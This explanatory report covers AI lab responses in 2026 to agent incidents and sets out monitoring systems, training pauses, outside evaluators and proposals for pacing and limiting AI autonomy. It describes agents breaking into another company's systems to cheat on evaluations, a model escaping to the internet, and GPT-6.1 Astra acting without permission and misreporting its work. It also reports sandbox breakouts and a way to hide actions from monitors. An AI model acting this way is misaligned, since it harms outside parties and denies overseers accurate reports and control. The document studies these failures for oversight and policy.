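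OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, it goes to staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

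This is a good rule because it calls for a stop when there is doubt. But it lets people halt an agent that has already acted, rather than requiring someone to approve the action first. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so software will do more of the checking.

### The evidence for restarting

In August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest run. It restarted the run ten days later, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place. The test results it published on 1 September were for Astra, but the restarted run was for future versions of Astra.

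OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and placed tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When an automated reviewer refused an action in another test, Astra never tried to get around the refusal. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 per cent for Sol and zero for Astra on what appears to be a similar test of overreach.

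Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a different result from the UK AI Security Institute, which found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Both results can be right because the tests used different tasks. Astra had learned to stay within its instructions in situations resembling the July incident, but this carried over only to some other situations, not to all others. A score of zero on a test modelled on a past incident is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different situation.

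Kahn reports that nine days after the restart, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry adopted shared safety standards.

### Eleven days in September

The August measures failed on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, well within the company's target, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. If the alert was of the most serious kind, they should have dismissed it or paused the run much sooner.

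OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was the closest it came to taking away its agents' independence, since a model without tools can't act on anything. The pause ended on 1 October, but the public didn't learn this until 23 October.

OpenAI said it resumed training because it had tested its defences, fixed the faults and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It had set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded in several ways. After July, OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that its agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services".

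That is useful evidence, and publishing it did not help OpenAI. It shows that the company looked hard and that its August defences had many holes, but it is less informative about how many remain. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that take more effort could still exist.

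On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

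When OpenAI resumed, it cut off internet access during frontier training and gave the state of alignment research as one reason. It was therefore relying on better containment, not claiming that its models could be trusted with internet access. Like OpenAI's sandboxes, the cut-off limits what the agents can reach but not how autonomously they work.

### The model that didn't ask

On 28 September, during the pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident. OpenAI meant it to do more complex work with less human help. In internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within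 its authorisation and on reporting its work.

These faults are especially serious in an autonomous AI worker. If an invoice agent pays a supplier without permission but records the payment, the manager can find it in the log. But if the agent reports that the invoice is still waiting for approval, she has no reason to check the log, so being able to read it gives her very little control.

Jain described a trade-off with what OpenAI calls "model laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Making a model more persistent can also make it more likely to go past a limit. Customers who want to leave an agent alone with a long job are paying for persistence, so OpenAI can't treat overreach as a separate fault that it can fix without making the product less useful.

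Shelving the model was a commercial sacrifice for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day. But OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, and GPT-6 Astra was already out. The decision kept one unreliable agent away from customers but didn't limit how independently a more reliable one could act.

### When the monitor stops a customer's agent

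The table sorts OpenAI's main responses by what they did.

| Response | Work delayed | Monitoring added | Agents' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Yes | No lasting limit announced |
| Safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, September | Parts of development and release | Yes | Lower when the monitor raises a flag |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Yes | Tool use suspended, then restored |
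| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 28 September | The October release | Not part of the decision | Customers didn't get this model |

The monitor on GPT-6 Astra is the partial exception. If it flags possible unauthorised activity by the model, it can pause the task, and a user of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may have to review the action before the agent continues. When a business runs the model through its own software, the task stops instead. Under this arrangement, an invoice agent could run unattended all week unless the monitor interrupted it.

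OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. It considers these interruptions a drawback and plans to reduce them, and it hopes that future models will be aligned well enough never to trigger the monitor. The monitor is the only measure that returns decisions to users, and OpenAI intends it to do so less often over time.

### Anthropic's response

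Anthropic described its response on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations, the kind of work in which the breaches happened, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Both steps delayed work, but Anthropic's own agents kept working on its main internal platform and model development continued.

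The company later delayed pre-training of its next model for six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on 2 December in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

### Staff who doubt the models can be released

Some employees think the delays are far too short. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

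By November these doubts extended to models that already existed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, because the models had proved hard or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. The sources are anonymous and may not be typical of their colleagues, so it is unclear from the report how widespread this view is, though it is not limited to one or two people.

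One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only products built with them. This would protect customers, but the models that broke into other companies' systems in July were internal models being tested. The models would also still do the work that OpenAI plans for its automated researcher, and they would do it inside the companies, where outsiders see least. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

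### Why "rogue" may be the wrong word

Much of the coverage called the agents "rogue". Techdirt rejected the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides more important issues. In the Fortune article *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) asked whether people should stop talking about faulty models as if they were human.

The evidence from July supports the objection. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, had expected to find that the agents' goal was to steal the answers to their tests. Instead, they had worked out a general method for cheating on any task in the evaluation. The break-in was a way to score well on a test that OpenAI had chosen. If a firm rewarded its invoice software for clearing invoices quickly and the software started approving forgeries, the firm would examine the reward and ask who had let the software make payments without a check.

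The word used for an agent's behavior affects which remedy looks sensible. Calling the agent "rogue" suggests safeguards and stronger containment, which is mostly what OpenAI added. Describing it as a system that took a forbidden route to a high score also raises questions about what developers reward and how many steps they let it take before a person checks. Developers can limit those steps without deciding whether a model has anything like intentions.

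Dropping the word doesn't make the behaviour less dangerous. War on the Rocks also warns against treating the agents as people, but says the technical explanation is in some ways more troubling, because it means agents can deceive without malice. Calling the model a faulty product doesn't make it easy to repair either, because developers shape its behaviour through training instead of writing it line by line. In July, some agents refused to join the attack while others took part.

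The same essay warns that the pauses may amount to "performative restraint", in which companies announce safeguards but decide for themselves what counts as enough. It gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing the incident and letting METR and Redwood Research examine it. But OpenAI chose the period they examined and supplied much of the data, and the outside review began only after OpenAI had noticed the problem. An outside rule that required tests to stop after unexplained contact between supposedly isolated agents would have forced OpenAI to stop them in May, before anyone understood what the contact meant.

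## What limits have Anthropic and OpenAI proposed since September 2026?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September 2026. On 30 November he set out principles for a law, and OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Anthropic's most concrete idea is a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to build the next one. OpenAI wants developers to agree on levels of capability and stay at each level until they can show that their safeguards are good enough.

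### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have given researchers little to study, since models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Current models can do these things.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first is that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, which he believes is mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The second was July's break-in at Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

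He gives no calculation for this forecast, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. If agents become more capable while their tendency to overstep stays the same, each incident can do more harm than the last. Extra time would then help only if developers use it to reduce that tendency.

By pacing, Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and protect them, and that outsiders confirm this. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

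1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer hosts a team of them on a continuing basis. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
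3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for the plan. President Trump refused a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to protect American dominance of AI. The companies could make quick progress only on the first step, because the second and third need governments.

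### How much the evaluators can see

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. If a company says it will wait before using a new model, an independent party has to be able to check whether it did.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that only METR has the fullest of three levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on those terms.

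OpenAI signed its agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI, using Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

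| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Separate questions agreed with each organisation |
| Talking to staff | Much as colleagues do | Limited; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
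| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR may publicly dispute | OpenAI may redact confidential information; Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |

Anthropic's embedded programme is close to what Amodei promised. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that staff can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic can redact only categories of information fixed in advance. In METR's earlier study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). McCandlish says that study is separate from the embedded programme. But outsiders still have to trust METR about whatever Anthropic withholds, and Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

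OpenAI's version gives assessors much less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although such models caused the July break-in. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first job on Amodei's list.

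Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed think the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their view. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. OpenAI's four assessments could still find serious faults in particular models or tests, but they couldn't show whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace.

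### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay turns the September plan into an outline for American legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would apply only to frontier developers and rest on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
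2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
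5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators could block the training or use of models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds.

The first three proposals would mainly give outsiders information and a way to act on it. The fourth would limit the pace, and the fifth would set a condition on safeguards. The first two would also apply to a company's private use of its own models, where most work on automated research happens. The company now decides alone how to use them.

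Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. He argues that voluntary restraint isn't enough, because a single company that ignored it could endanger the public.

### How the waiting period works

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Today's models can't do it, he writes, but they may be able to soon. Since AI already does a great deal of ordinary work on new models, a simple ban on using AI in research isn't practical. The waiting period limits the newest model instead:

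1. A company finishes training a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
2. For a fixed time, nobody may use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The company can go on using its older models for that.
3. People study the new model in the meantime. They may also use it for safety and security work. In Anthropic's own trial, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), this applies once the company has judged the model safe to use internally.
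4. When the time is up, the model can help to build its successor. Under the proposed law, an agency could extend the wait.

Amodei wants the law to start with a period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is testing a 14-day period on itself. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports his comparison to a nuclear reactor's control rod, which keeps a chain reaction from getting out of control.

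An invented example shows the difference between a 14-day and a 60-day wait. Suppose each new model takes 100 days to build with the newest model's help, and the previous model is half as useful. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the previous model do seven days' worth of work. The remaining work takes 93 days, so the successor arrives on day 107. During a 60-day wait, they do 30 days' worth and have 70 left, so the successor arrives on day 130. If the same thing happens in every round, the loop runs as follows.

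| Model finished | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First successor | Day 100 | Day 107 | Day 130 | Day 145 |
| Second successor | Day 200 | Day 214 | Day 260 | Day 290 |
| Third successor | Day 300 | Day 321 | Day 390 | Day 435 |

By the third successor, Anthropic's trial has caused a total delay of three weeks, and the proposed law a delay of three to four and a half months. If the older model were nearly as useful as the new one, the wait would cause much less delay.

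A fixed wait also has more effect as the loop gets faster. Suppose AI cut the time for each model from 100 days to 20. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the round to 27 days, an increase of 35 per cent instead of 7 per cent. With a 60-day wait, researchers using the older model would finish the next model in 40 days, before they were allowed to use the current one. This is the best argument for a waiting period, since it causes little delay while progress is slow and slows the loop most when people have the least time to understand each model.

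Based on his modelling, Lifland predicts that a company keeping a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. That is roughly a quarter of the delay he expects from a 60-to-90-day wait, so the trial is probably most useful as practice, which Lifland also counts in its favour.

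The rule's wording leaves at least two ways around it. The legal version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could split one large improvement into several small ones and never trigger the wait. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police. A method that stops a model from gaming its tests makes the model safer but probably also more useful. Someone would have to decide which purpose a project served, and evaluators with as little access as OpenAI's often couldn't tell.

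### The six-week delay

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei will extend the delay if needed. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

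Lifland's model gives a much smaller figure. In it, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the company can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. Both could be right, since Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in a race, while Lifland is estimating how much time it gives everyone else.

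The six weeks may matter more for the work staff do in them. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic tells investors in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

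### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

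The first principle applies even to perfectly aligned AI, which does exactly what people want. Altman and Brockman argue that such AI may still be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. In the invoice firm, an honest agent might propose a new way of financing the whole supply chain that saves money but is too complicated for anyone there to follow. The manager could refuse it, but she would have no good grounds for choosing either way, so her approval would add very little.

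The limits could rise if developers become more confident in their methods for keeping AI safe, or if people become more capable. Altman and Brockman don't explain how people would become more capable. They leave society to decide how far AI should ultimately exceed human intelligence.

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because its models keep getting harder to monitor. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was better at avoiding monitoring than earlier models, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Pachocki had proposed a more specific version earlier in November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree not to cross a measured limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

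### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limits of this kind need a common measure of capability. OpenAI's leading candidate is perplexity (unrelated to the AI company of that name), which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure perplexity, a tester takes text the model hasn't trained on and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

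Suppose the text "The invoice is overdue" has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 25, 50 and 25 per cent.

1. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and drop the minus sign, which gives 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39.
2. Average them. The result, 1.04, is the log-perplexity.
3. Raise the constant *e*, about 2.718, to that power. The result, 2.83, is the perplexity.

On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a model that gave every token a 50 per cent chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

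OpenAI's published scores happen to cover almost the same range. The second column of this table is calculated from the first, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
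| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which he can't predict |

Small changes in the score came with very large changes in ability. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which score. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about the next step down, but it also makes any particular limit partly a guess.

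He expects that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics. He prefers measuring perplexity to counting how many researchers AI has replaced because perplexity would reflect such a jump no matter how much of the work people had done.

### The weaknesses OpenAI concedes

Pachocki lists four problems with the measure. The first is that companies' scores are hard to compare because they test on different text and train on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders don't have, so third parties can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Microsoft has shown a partial solution. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same text and scored 0.819, close to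 the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because the two companies' models divide text into tokens in the same way. For models that divide text differently, Suleyman suggests measuring prediction per byte.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses improvements made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, including the move from chatbots to agents. For anyone worried about AI workers, this is the most serious of the four problems. It is also why OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which it hasn't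 named.

The fourth problem is that some text is unpredictable, so no model can score zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would have closed about a fifth of the remaining gap, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would close half of it. Equal steps on the scale would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability, so the thresholds would need to get closer together as scores fall.

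Perplexity is also a weak measure for OpenAI's first principle, which concerns AI's intelligence relative to people, because OpenAI hasn't published a human score. Even if it did, a person's skill at guessing the next fragment of a program would be a poor guide to how much of an AI system's work that person could understand. Perplexity suits the second principle, which has a series of thresholds, much better.

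Reactions to the publication itself were warmer. Cotra, of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Anthropic hasn't done so because it prefers tests of specific capabilities, but Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a concrete alternative. He concedes that the legal quiet period after Anthropic's share sale, which lasts until 14 December, may make disclosure difficult.

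### Too weak, or too much power for regulators

Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. He supports the first three principles but wants a longer waiting period. He also objects that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination, as if a slowdown in the United States alone could make the risks very small. Amodei included global coordination in his September plan and restated it in November, so they disagree about how much depends on it.

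In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that the first two principles are too weak. The major developers already test their models before release, and a company could write a risk report that met every requirement but revealed very little. He cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. He sees embedded evaluators as a partial answer, which makes the limits on their access more important. The power to block a model would also give the tests more force than he allows, if regulators were willing to use it.

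Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Amodei answers proposals like this with his general argument against a pause.

Others think the proposals would give regulators too much power and allow regulatory capture, in which large companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the criticism of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He says that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down, and that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let them "close the club behind them".

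The first half of this objection is stronger than the second. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but he says little about what would happen if the agency were captured or wrong. The second half fits the proposals less well because they exempt smaller companies, and the waiting period would most hurt whoever had the best model, which is often Anthropic. Still, a company trying to catch up would face the full cost of audits and resident evaluators just as it reached the frontier, when the leaders could already afford them easily.

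Rivals don't have to follow the voluntary steps. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to the same report, and Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Both proposals leave much unspecified. OpenAI hasn't said who would enforce its limits or what part governments would play, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Altman had already called this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. Amodei is more specific. He gives a length for the waiting period and wants a qualified agency to have the power to extend it, but he proposes no values for the capability thresholds and leaves it to Congress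 to decide when any of this would start.

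## Has any developer adopted an explicit ceiling on autonomy?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all spoken in favour of restraint, but none of their leading statements sets an autonomy ceiling for everything the company builds. Such a ceiling would name something none of the company's agents will do without human involvement, however capable they become. Microsoft has a rule like this for one product, its invoice agent. The closest general statements are Amodei's warning against full recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's pledge about human control, and Suleyman's plans for a "humanist superintelligence". Their value depends on what each one limits, whether the company has committed to it, whether the company can reverse it alone, and whether outsiders can check compliance.

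### Amodei on full recursive self-improvement

Amodei's statement at least addresses autonomy, since it is about what AI does without people. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the whole passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In the passage, Amodei describes a spectrum from models writing code to filter data, which companies have allowed for years, to models building their own successors without any "human intervention and understanding". He calls only the far end "dangerous and ill-advised".

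He doesn't say that Anthropic never will. His promise that Anthropic would stop applies only if the company came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, so a company confident in its safety work could go ahead.

Even if the statement were a firm promise, it would rule out very little. Suppose Claude designs, trains and tests a new model over two months and gives one researcher a 20-page summary, and she approves the model as the starting point for the next one. AI has done nearly all the work, but this isn't the extreme that Amodei describes, because a person has intervened and understood something. Amodei recognizes this gap and asks for "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes". But he proposes to draw it with the waiting period, which delays a new model's work on its successors and doesn't limit how much it may do afterwards.

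Anthropic's records showed no fully autonomous AI research (AL5) in August, but the company presented that figure as a measurement, not a limit. It could set a ceiling by promising to keep the figure at zero, and METR, its embedded evaluator, could check.

A promise like this is easiest to make early, while models still take a long time to build. If a person needs five days to review the plan for each new model, the review adds 5 per cent to the schedule of a model that takes 100 days to build, but 25 per cent to one that takes 20.

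Häggström argues that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out is too short. He assumes, generously in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic couldn't stop. Six waits would add up to only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, without conditions.

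Readers who think the danger is smaller will give more weight to Amodei's worry that rivals would pull ahead. But that worry is a much weaker objection to a narrow ceiling than to stopping, because a company that keeps a person in charge of each new model could otherwise work as fast as before.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had suggested a broader idea, a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing AI development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, it wanted the leading laboratories to take part and to be able to show credibly that they had slowed. This, too, would have limited the pace of development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down.

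### OpenAI's pledge about control

OpenAI uses firmer words. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and OpenAI calls this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that in November 2025 OpenAI wanted nobody to deploy superintelligent systems without robust methods to align and control them. The new pledge also covers building them, which matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

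But the pledge applies only to superintelligence, and it protects control by humanity as a whole rather than by any particular person. Suppose every manufacturer in a country hands all its clerks' decisions to agents, which pay its invoices, settle its disputes and bargain with other firms' agents. If the agents are about as good as skilled accountants, the pledge doesn't apply to them. If they are far better, OpenAI could still argue that people were in control, because each firm could change its policy or switch its agents off.

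People can also lose control gradually. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and Brockman strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI. Altman thinks preventing this requires accounting for competitive pressure and for both accidental and intentional transfers of control. He describes the danger well, but the pledge contains no test for when control has been handed over. A company that requires approval for 100 kinds of decision could drop the approvals one by one, each for a sensible reason, and nobody could say at which step it had surrendered control.

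The limits OpenAI proposes alongside the pledge would apply to capability, and they depend on standards that developers haven't agreed on. For now, OpenAI interprets its own pledge, and its outside assessors have no mandate to check whether the company keeps it.

Mowshowitz doubts that any laboratory has a plan for keeping a promise like this. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that most AI leaders know people don't want to hand control to AI, but hope to work out an alternative later. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, for example, wants to use monitoring and well-aligned AI to keep dangerous AI in check. Mowshowitz says this would require capping the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that. The only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one is not to build superintelligence.

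He may be right about superintelligence, since approval means little when people can't understand what they are approving. His argument is weaker against a ceiling on today's agents, because people can still check much of their work.

### Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence"

Suleyman is the only one of the three to promise restrictions on autonomy itself. In an essay on interest.co.nz, he writes that Microsoft's project is "explicitly about avoiding, at all costs, an unbounded entity with total autonomy". He also says a humanist superintelligence can't have total autonomy or the capacity to self-improve, according to Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, which summarizes coverage of his interview with Semafor.

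In his 2025 essay for Microsoft, Suleyman also asks for restrictions on autonomy in addition to containment, safety and alignment with human values, which he calls "basics but not enough". A ceiling on autonomy has to hold even after a company trusts its AI, because a limit that lapses at that point is only a safeguard condition. OpenAI's proposal also covers perfectly aligned AI, but it limits intelligence rather than autonomy.

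Suleyman's words still allow a great deal of independence. A level 5 invoice agent doesn't have total autonomy, because it works under a policy that people wrote and they can switch it off. On this reading, Microsoft has ruled out only an AI that nobody can stop. His other phrase, "high degrees of autonomy", would rule out more, perhaps everything above level 3, but he doesn't tie it to a level.

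The rule against self-improvement has the same problem. If it means that no AI may contribute to its successor, Microsoft would have to keep its coding agents out of its own model development. If it means only that a model may not improve itself without an engineer involved, it rules out roughly what Amodei warns against.

Suleyman's preference for specialised systems doesn't settle the question either. Microsoft can build specialised products on a general model such as its MAI-2 Base, but then only the products are restricted, and a change of settings may be enough to remove the restriction.

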